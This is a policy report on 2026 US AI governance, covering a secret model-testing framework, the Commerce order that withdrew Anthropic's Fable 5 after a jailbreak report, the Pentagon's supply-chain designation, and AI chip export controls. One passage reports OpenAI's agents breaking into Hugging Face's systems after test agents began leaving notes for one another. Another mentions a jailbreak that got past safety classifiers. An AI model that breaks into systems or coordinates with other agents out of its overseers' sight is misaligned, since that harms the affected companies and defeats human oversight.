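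The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, yet in August the White House official spoke as if the framework were unclassified. Either someone has classified it since, or the two statements conflict. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* says the refusal came despite a September agreement between the two sides. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for refusing.

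### Is the secrecy justified?

There are good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a published list of dangerous skills would help attackers decide what to look for. Classified tests can also draw on what the intelligence agencies know about real weaknesses. Even *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), one of the most detailed critiques of the framework, accepts that some technical detail should be secret.

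These reasons don't apply to the rules of the review, such as when the 30 days begin and what happens when they run out. De Mooy compares the framework with export controls on encryption and hardware, where the government published the thresholds that triggered a license requirement, such as the length of an encryption key, but kept its assessment methods classified. Officials could similarly describe, in general terms, the abilities that qualify a model as covered. They could also publish how many models they reviewed each year, how long the reviews took, and what the outcomes were.

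Whether to publish the list of trusted partners is a harder question. Publication would reveal to attackers which organizations hold a powerful hacking tool, and companies have ordinary commercial reasons to keep their customers' names private. But early access is valuable, and De Mooy says that about 100 organizations had it by August under unpublished criteria. The government could publish the criteria without the names.

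People who otherwise largely disagree have objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter federal rules, compared the framework to a rulebook that only the companies can read. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers worry customers will come to prefer models that appear to have government approval. These developers were also mostly absent when officials explained what approval involves.

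### What a voluntary system can and cannot do

Voluntary participation made the system quick to set up. Officials were clearing trusted partners 23 days after Trump signed the order, whereas BIS never finished its permanent reporting rule. Voluntary participation also avoided the kind of legal dispute that surrounded the Defense Production Act, because the government doesn't need a statute to accept an offer of access.

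Critics object that a developer has no way to appeal. De Mooy wants developers to get a written explanation, a path out of any restriction, and an appeal to another government authority. The lack of an appeal would matter little if the review were purely voluntary, because a company that disagreed with the NSA could release its model anyway. But a person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the system relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). After the action against Anthropic in June, a developer would have good reason to think that refusing could hurt it. That pressure probably makes the review more effective, but it also makes the lack of an appeal hard to defend.

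The same pressure is weaker on foreign developers and small companies, which have less to lose from a quarrel with the government than the large US developers that sell to it. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. The order's criteria are narrow, since its benchmark measures only cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping someone make a biological weapon could fall outside them. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements if the developer was willing.

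The order's review also comes late in a model's development. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan reports that OpenAI's researchers traced the incident to early May, when agents in a test of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another. A review of nearly finished models would have come too late to prevent that. The framework's limits on employee access address internal use, but apparently only during the review.

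The government also needs enough skilled people to do the testing. CISA, one of the three agencies responsible for the benchmark, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials under Trump, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The NSA is much better equipped, but almost everything it finds will stay classified.

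## Federal orders against a single company or model

On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get an export license before letting any foreigner use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first time the government had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Ten days before the Commerce order, Trump had signed the executive order that disclaimed mandatory licensing.

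### Four days from launch to withdrawal

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public on June 9 with much stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that look like hacking. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the launch several times and that nobody objected.

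Anthropic's relations with the national security agencies were already poor. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a dispute over who could use the first version of Mythos. The administration had approved a list of 111 organizations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. News reports named SK Telecom, which denied any such ties. The National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

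Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on June 11 during a White House call about something else, and officials asked him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning. June 12 went as follows, in Eastern time:

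- Early in the day, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable.
- At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat" that they did not explain.
- At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposing the license requirement.
- At about 10 p.m., users lost access.

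The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic had a fair chance to avoid the order. David Sacks, who still advised the White House, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused (Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026)). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. These accounts could both be true if officials asked repeatedly but didn't give Anthropic the details it needed to judge the problem.

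### How a limit on foreigners removed the models for everyone

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, Commerce's regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country, called a deemed export. Here, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The term includes a Canadian engineer working in San Francisco on a temporary visa, but not one with a green card.

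Lutnick imposed the requirement through an "is informed" letter, a private notice to the company that takes effect immediately. Commerce has regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Lutnick's letter was far broader, covering every foreign person in the world. He also warned of criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report.

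Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. If Commerce's reading of the law was right, a single reply to a foreign student in Chicago could have been a violation. Anthropic's foreign employees and users in allied countries also lost access.

Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that officials wanted the model off the market for everyone and chose export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by withdrawing it. The 1 p.m. demand supports this, because officials asked Anthropic to take the models down for everyone, including Americans.

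### What ended the controls

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, but talks stalled on Tuesday. Officials were reportedly insisting on safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer knows how to build. On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations use Mythos 5, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's (Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026)). Anthropic described the organizations as US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic brought Fable back online on July 1.

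By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic says researchers at CAISI, the federal testing body, tried both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

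Lutnick's June 30 letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter has no criteria for reimposing the controls and does not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal.

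In its own, more detailed announcement, Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside federal testers, and a large amount of computing power for joint research. Trump's June order had invited developers to offer early access voluntarily. Anthropic had worked with government testers for nearly two years, but it made these new promises while trying to get its best product back on sale.

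### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day Mythos 5 partly returned, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch (Center for American Progress). OpenAI limited the release at the White House's request, after consulting the president's science office and the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report summarized in PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*.

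No law or letter required the delay. OpenAI said the delay was the best way to reach a wider release, but that it didn't "believe this kind of government access process should become the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing*, 2026). Axios reported on July 8 that the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI went ahead the next day, ending a 13-day restriction.

The GPT-5.6 case also shows that hostility to Anthropic can't fully explain the government's actions in June. Many people suspected that the Fable order was punishment for Anthropic's earlier quarrel with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by publicly celebrating the order. But two weeks later officials held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6. OpenAI is Anthropic's main rival, and its chief executive had just sat beside Trump at the G7 summit. Hostility may still explain why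 OpenAI got a request before its launch while Anthropic got a 90-minute deadline after its own.

### Does export law support the order?

One of the two powers Lutnick cited is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in listed countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give this concern a factual basis. But a rule about particular countries is an odd justification for restricting users in Britain or Japan, and the firm calls the worldwide requirement unprecedented.

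The other power is section 4817 of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The section's examples of such controls include informing a person that a license is required, which helps the government. But the section also sets out a process for identifying those technologies. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed the required interagency review and public notice (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)).

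In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that none was required. He said "is informed" letters don't necessarily go through the process used for license applications, which the State, Defense and Energy Departments review (S&P Global, 2026). Even if that is true of such letters in general, section 4817 may not have allowed Commerce to skip the review in this case.

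An even more basic problem is whether using a model over the internet is an export at all. The answer depends on what Commerce was controlling:

- **The model weights.** They fit most easily, because whoever holds them has the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model. Controlling them would affect foreign employees who handle the weights, and hardly any customers.
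- **The model's answers.** Export rules define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. Most answers have nothing to do with controlled items, though, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves.
- **Access to the running model.** This is what the order restricted in practice, and it is where the government's case is weakest.

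The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The opinions were still on its website in June 2026. BIS also said in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not in itself a release. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that most members thought Commerce lacked that power.

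Commerce's best reply is probably that access may gradually transfer the technology through distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of distilling its models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer it into something like the source code. If the possibility of reverse engineering doesn't make sharing object code a controlled release, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make every chat with a model one.

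The comparison is good but not decisive, because developers routinely use distillation and it can be done at scale. Still, distillation is a better reason to limit suspicious bulk use than to cut off every foreign user. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework at least "facially plausible", while Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground". Bullock's view seems more accurate for ordinary users, who never receive the weights.

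### What review a company can get

A company that receives an "is informed" letter can apply for the license. Commerce's regulations allow up to 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, five times as long as Anthropic's negotiations took. A company can also ask Commerce to reconsider, but the department would then be reviewing its own decision.

Export controls are hard to challenge in court because Congress exempted them from the provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act that let judges strike down arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that the Commerce Department exceeded its statutory powers or violated the Constitution. It could make a free-speech claim, for example, because courts have sometimes treated published computer code as protected speech. But judges tend to defer to the executive branch on national security.

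Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, so the government could argue that the case was moot. A short order can therefore do a lot of commercial damage and end before a judge rules on it.

### The case for acting first

The government had good reason to worry. By Anthropic's own account, Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts, and only the safeguards kept Fable's users from accessing those abilities. A credible company that knew the model well had just reported a way around those safeguards. Officials could not have known within hours how much the technique made possible, and attackers might have found it too.

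Federal officials also had few alternatives. The classified benchmark and the voluntary framework were not due until August, Congress had not passed a law for suspending dangerous models, and Anthropic had declined to withdraw Fable. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* describes the government's reasoning as stopping the export first and judging the technical facts later. The Center for American Progress, a strong critic, says the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar.

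But the public evidence suggests that the jailbreak was minor. Anthropic tested at least eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI, and all of them could write the one demonstration attack in Amazon's report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but Katie Moussouris, the head of the security firm Luta Security, read the report at Anthropic's invitation and also thought the government had overreacted. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the kinds of questions that defenders ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

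The government has published no evidence to the contrary. Kessler told the House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, and that assessing models was CAISI's job. In the reported testimony, Kessler did not say what CAISI had found before the letter went out.

This is a reasonable case for taking Fable offline for a few days, but not for 18, since checking whether weaker models could do the same thing should not have taken that long. One official gave Axios a broader reason, that any model at the level of Mythos or above should wait until the government had strengthened its own defenses. That could justify delaying a launch, but if Anthropic's account is right, officials knew the launch date in advance and didn't ask for a delay.

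### The Pentagon's supply-chain designation

The government can also pressure a company by being its customer. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The terms prohibited using Anthropic's models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts.

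Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the dates from the court's opinion. On February 24 Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the new term, and Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally found that using Anthropic's Claude models in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. On March 6 the department ordered its staff to remove the company's products within 180 days. Trump had separately told all federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's products.

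The designation goes further than canceling a contract, because it also bars defense contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. The government had never before applied it to a US company. Hegseth relied on two statutes, and Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a different court. The two courts reached opposite results.

| | Federal district court, Northern California | Federal appeals court, D.C. Circuit |
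|---|---|---|
| Date | August 27, 2026 | September 25, 2026 |
| Statute | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Result | Anthropic won on all but one claim | Anthropic lost, two judges to one |
| Main reason | The designation was unconstitutional retaliation | Anthropic's restrictions were a risk covered by the statute, whatever its motives |

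The dispute in the D.C. Circuit was mostly about the meaning of a few verbs in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product to disrupt or deny its use. Anthropic argued that this language is aimed at hostile actors such as foreign spies. The majority held that it concerns "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". On this reading, a supplier that can stop the military from using a tool in a certain way is a risk even if its reasons are honest and the limit is written into the contract.

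Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding from the law's wording and history that Congress meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. This is the more natural reading of a list that begins with sabotage. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, warns that ordinary license terms could now put any contractor at risk of exclusion.

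The Pentagon has a fair point that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how the military uses its weapons. But it could have upheld that principle by buying from another supplier. OpenAI signed a contract for AI on classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the exclusion under the 2018 law in place despite Anthropic's win in California. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had given the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). Morse considers a rehearing likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026)).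 The request was still pending when Morse wrote on November 20.

### Political neutrality as a contract condition

Other purchasing rules concern model outputs. Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. The models should answer factual questions truthfully, and their developers should not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless a user asks for them or can readily see them.

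The White House budget office issued guidance on the contract terms in December 2025. A vendor can show that it complies by providing documents such as its usage policy and a description of the model, without handing over the weights. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the terms and failed to fix the problem, the vendor has to pay for removing the model.

These conditions could also affect models sold outside government, because developers may prefer to train one model for all customers. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's political content before allowing its release. It gives no example, but a secret approval process would make such a demand hard to detect.

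### The argument that this is de facto licensing

Critics on the left and right describe the result in much the same way. The Center for American Progress argues that the president now sets the standards for powerful models, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public can have them, without a statute. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, had predicted that the June order would create an involuntary licensing system. In *What Should Be Done* (2026), published on June 26, it says the Fable and GPT-5.6 cases proved the prediction right. Its main complaint is that nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval.

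They don't all want the same remedy. The Center wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and court review. In *The Fable Fiasco*, the free-market R Street Institute objects that the order against Anthropic was the preclearance Trump had disclaimed, with even less process than the voluntary framework.

Some of the best evidence for the critics comes from officials. One told Axios that any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration. When a congressman asked what would make the next company volunteer, Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread and that developers now knew about them, S&P Global reported. A program is not voluntary if the government threatens sanctions against companies that stay out.

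There are reasonable objections to the label. Commerce issued its order against only one company, and the same official said that other models then available were not national security threats. Most developers could release the models they wanted to. Both cases also date from June, before the framework was finished, so officials may have been improvising more than following a settled system. Just Security argued that courts would quickly block a permit system with no statute behind it.

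That last objection is less reassuring because companies are unlikely to sue. OpenAI had no order to challenge, and Anthropic complied within hours and negotiated. For a developer losing sales every day, giving officials what they want is usually cheaper than winning a lawsuit months later. The government can therefore control releases in practice even if its legal position is weak.

"De facto licensing" is a fair description of how the government treated the most capable hacking models in the summer of 2026. This treatment was in some ways worse than ordinary licensing. A company seeking approval for a new drug knows what evidence it must submit and can challenge a refusal in court. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, called the government's process for AI models "almost vibes-based" (PYMNTS).

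Anthropic did not object to the government having such a power. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had written that officials should be able to block a frontier model if outside assessment found its risks unacceptable, with protections against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. After the order, the company repeated that it wanted such decisions made through a fair and transparent process set by statute.

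## Export controls on AI chips

Chip controls have a stronger legal basis than the order against Anthropic, because a chip is a physical object and shipping one to China is plainly an export. The list of chips that Chinese companies can buy has changed several times since the first restrictions in October 2022, most sharply under Trump.

### How a chip comes under control

BIS sorts chips mainly by their TPP, for which its rules give this formula:

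TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of combined multiply-and-add operations per second, in trillions. The speeds that manufacturers quote already include the 2. Nvidia's H200 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The H200 is twice as fast at 8 bits, but the result is the same, so a seller gains nothing by quoting the speed at a different precision. BIS also ignores the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for calculations in which half the numbers are zero.

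The main threshold is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The controls also cover some slower chips with high performance per square millimeter of silicon, since a buyer could otherwise replace one big chip with several small ones.

Whether a covered chip needs a license depends on where it is going and who is buying it. Under BIS's October 2023 rules, sellers need a license to export to China, Macau, other countries under a US arms embargo, and a further group including much of the Middle East and Central Asia. They also need one to sell to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it takes delivery. The unenforced AI Diffusion Rule would have extended licensing worldwide.

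Officials then apply one of two review policies. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the license unless the applicant gives them a strong reason to grant it. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular chip, buyer and use without that presumption. Neither policy entitles anyone to a license, but companies will rarely make business plans that depend on getting one under a presumption of denial.

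### From the first controls to the 2025 sales deals

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had a processing performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more. Nvidia's A100 met both tests. Nvidia then slowed the links on its A100 and H100 to 400 GB/s and sold these versions in China as the A800 and H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s.

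BIS dropped the link-speed test in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit the new limits. Its TPP is only about 2,370, which made it poor for training, but its memory is faster than the H100's, so it was still good for running finished models.

The Trump administration began requiring licenses for the H20 in April 2025 but reversed course within months. It started issuing licenses in July, and in August it announced that Nvidia and AMD could sell certain chips to approved Chinese buyers if the government got 15% of the proceeds, according to Fortune (2025). Officials never put the 15% share into a regulation. Nvidia's finance chief said the government had only expressed an "expectation" of the money, and the company warned investors that such a request could lead to litigation, Fortune reported. Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December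 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much faster H200 in China in exchange for a 25% share.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) turned that announcement into a regulation on January 15, 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the license requirement. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau if the chip has a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s.

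| Chip | 16-bit speed (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | about 2,370 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | about 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 1,307 | about 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 (Blackwell) | about 2,250 | about 36,000 | about 8,000 | No |

The MI325X is less than 1% below the TPP limit, and BIS names it and the H200 as examples of eligible chips. The B200, from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, exceeds both limits and remains subject to the presumption of denial.

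The bandwidth limit addresses the weakness in TPP that the H20 exposed. To produce each token of an answer, a chip must read the model's weights from memory. A dense model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits takes up 70 gigabytes. An H200 can read that about 69 times a second and a B200 about 114 times, which roughly caps the tokens per second a single user can get. When a chip serves many users at once, one read of the weights serves all of them, so TPP matters more.

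To get case-by-case review, the exporter has to certify that:

- the total TPP of the chip exported to China and Macau is no more than half the total shipped to US customers for use in the United States, counted from when the chip went on sale;
- the exports will not delay any US order or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for US users;
- no military, intelligence or weapons program will use the chips, either directly or by remote access;
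- the buyer screens its cloud customers, and the exporter has given BIS a list of any from China, Russia, Iran and five other places;
- an independent laboratory with US headquarters will check every shipment in the United States, though it can test a sample from each batch.

A buyer that rents out the chips also has to keep model weights trained on them from going to undisclosed users without BIS's permission.

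The volume cap permits large exports because it is set at half of all past US sales of a product. If US customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could export 500,000. Those chips would have a combined peak speed of about 5 × 10^20 operations per second, five times the size of the computing cluster that Biden's order required owners to report. Running together at 40% of that speed, they could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six days. The cap does block new chips made only for China, as the H20 was, because they have no US sales.

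The supply condition could prove much stricter. TSMC makes the H200 and Blackwell on closely related production processes, so almost any new H200 arguably takes capacity from a better chip. A literal reading of the condition would leave Nvidia with little to export beyond its existing stock.

BIS can check sales figures and test results fairly easily, but finding out who logs in to a data center in Shenzhen is much harder. For that information, exporters' certifications depend largely on what Chinese buyers tell them. The rule also treats the same Chinese company differently by location, allowing case-by-case review of H200s for its data center in Shanghai but keeping a presumption of denial for its data center in Malaysia.

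The 25% payment is separate from the BIS rule. It is a tariff that Trump imposed on January 14 on certain advanced chips entering the United States, under a 1962 law on imports that threaten national security. Chips for US data centers are exempt. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the BIS rule covers only exports from the United States, so a chip bound for China must first enter the United States and incur the tariff, which is $7,500 on a chip declared at $30,000.

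The use of an import tariff has a legal purpose. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act forbids charging a fee for a license application. The 15% share of 2025 would have been vulnerable on both grounds. An import tariff is easier to defend, although a court might still ask whether it is in effect an export tax.

### Few sales, because Beijing held back

Nvidia received a license in February 2026 for a small number of H200s, according to Newsquawk's *NVIDIA (NVDA) confirms it was granted a US licence in February*. By May, BIS had cleared sales to more than ten Chinese companies, but Beijing had not formally approved the imports (MLex, *Nvidia excludes China data center revenue from outlook amid H200 delay*, 2026).

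Nvidia shipped the first H200 chips to China in the quarter that ended on July 26. TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) puts these sales at less than 1% of Nvidia's $89 billion in data center revenue. At about $30,000 each, that is fewer than 30,000 chips, and the tariff would have raised at most about $220 million. In its November forecast, Nvidia again assumed no revenue from data center chips in China, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

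Nvidia has said the licenses granted in May did not generate much interest (Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026)). Pressure from Beijing explains the low sales better than a lack of demand does. Reuters reported at the end of 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026, and in January that Chinese customs officials were telling agents the chips were not permitted. The Chinese government has a motive to discourage purchases, since H200 orders take business from Huawei and other domestic chipmakers.

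### Smuggling and rented chips

Some chips reach China without a license. Typically, a company in a third country buys servers, claiming they are for local use, and then ships them to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence comes from court cases, online sellers and press reports, which capture an unknown share of the trade. The middle estimate is more than four times the largest number of H200s that Nvidia could have sold legally in that first quarter of shipments.

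On December 8, 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged Shuwei Shao, the head of a Chinese electronics company, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China, partly for Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore. The indictment also names two former officials of a US server maker, and the case involves more than 1,000 servers, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). At the usual eight chips per server, that would be at least 8,000 chips. Prosecutors have yet to prove the charges, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing.

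Five days earlier, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had testified to the Senate Banking Committee. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. At the hearing he told the committee's chairman, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). In his written testimony, he maintained that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

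That defense depends on what Nvidia knew. Huang had privately told House members that some chips ended up in China, and a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to Nvidia, which would show what warnings the company received (Gioino (2026), in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Senators also asked Huang about an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials accuse of ties to Chinese intelligence, an allegation China denies. Huang testified that he had no sign of such ties and did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips.

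CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces blistering questions on chip scandal* reports that Huang answered "Not that I recall" when asked at the hearing whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling. The committee authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Lutnick in case he did not appear on December 17.

A Chinese developer can also rent chips that stay abroad instead of smuggling them. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, cited reports of Chinese developers using advanced US chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). For years this was probably legal in most cases under BIS's advice on cloud software. The January 2026 rule restricts remote users only as a condition of licenses for chips going to China and Macau. BIS's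 remote-access rule of November 19 addresses rented chips more directly, but a later administration could withdraw it.

### Three bills in the defense bill

On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. The bill includes the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, all of which concern chips. None of the three had become law as of December 9. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote that week. The bill would then need Senate approval and the president's signature.

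The AI OVERWATCH Act seeks to limit the president's freedom to negotiate by giving Congress power over exports of advanced chips and blocking sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. BIS already applies a presumption of denial to export licenses for those chips, so the ban would change little at first. But Trump reversed policy on the H20 within months and then opened the way for H200 sales, and the act would prevent him from doing the same with Blackwell while the ban lasted. The defense bill would also direct Commerce to require licenses for remote access to AI chips.

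The Chip Security Act would address smuggling by requiring exporters to put location tracking on advanced chips and notify the government if a chip was diverted or tampered with. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42–0 in March.

One way to track a chip is to time its replies. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip returns an answer signed with a secret key. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds, it is at most 500 kilometers away, because the signal has to travel both ways. A chip in Beijing, about 4,500 kilometers away, would need at least 45 milliseconds. A smuggler cannot make the reply arrive sooner, so the main ways to cheat are to extract the key or keep the chip offline. Huang told the Senate that Nvidia had deployed technology called Fleet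 Intelligence to help detect smuggling.

An industry group whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google wants Congress to drop the tracking requirement. It argues that even the impression of US government control over chips would make foreign buyers distrust them. The worry is reasonable, since Beijing has already questioned Nvidia about possible "backdoors". But Congress could limit the requirement to systems that report a rough location, which are much less intrusive than systems that can read data or shut a chip down.

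The MATCH Act would require the Commerce and State Departments to work with allied governments to keep advanced chipmaking equipment from companies in hostile countries. If an ally did not act, US controls would apply to its companies' equipment. The main target is ASML, which can still sell China some versions of its older deep-ultraviolet machines. The Dutch government has objected on ASML's behalf. Chris McGuire, a White House official under Biden who supports strict controls, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the House version is softer than the original but would still stop exports of several critical tools.

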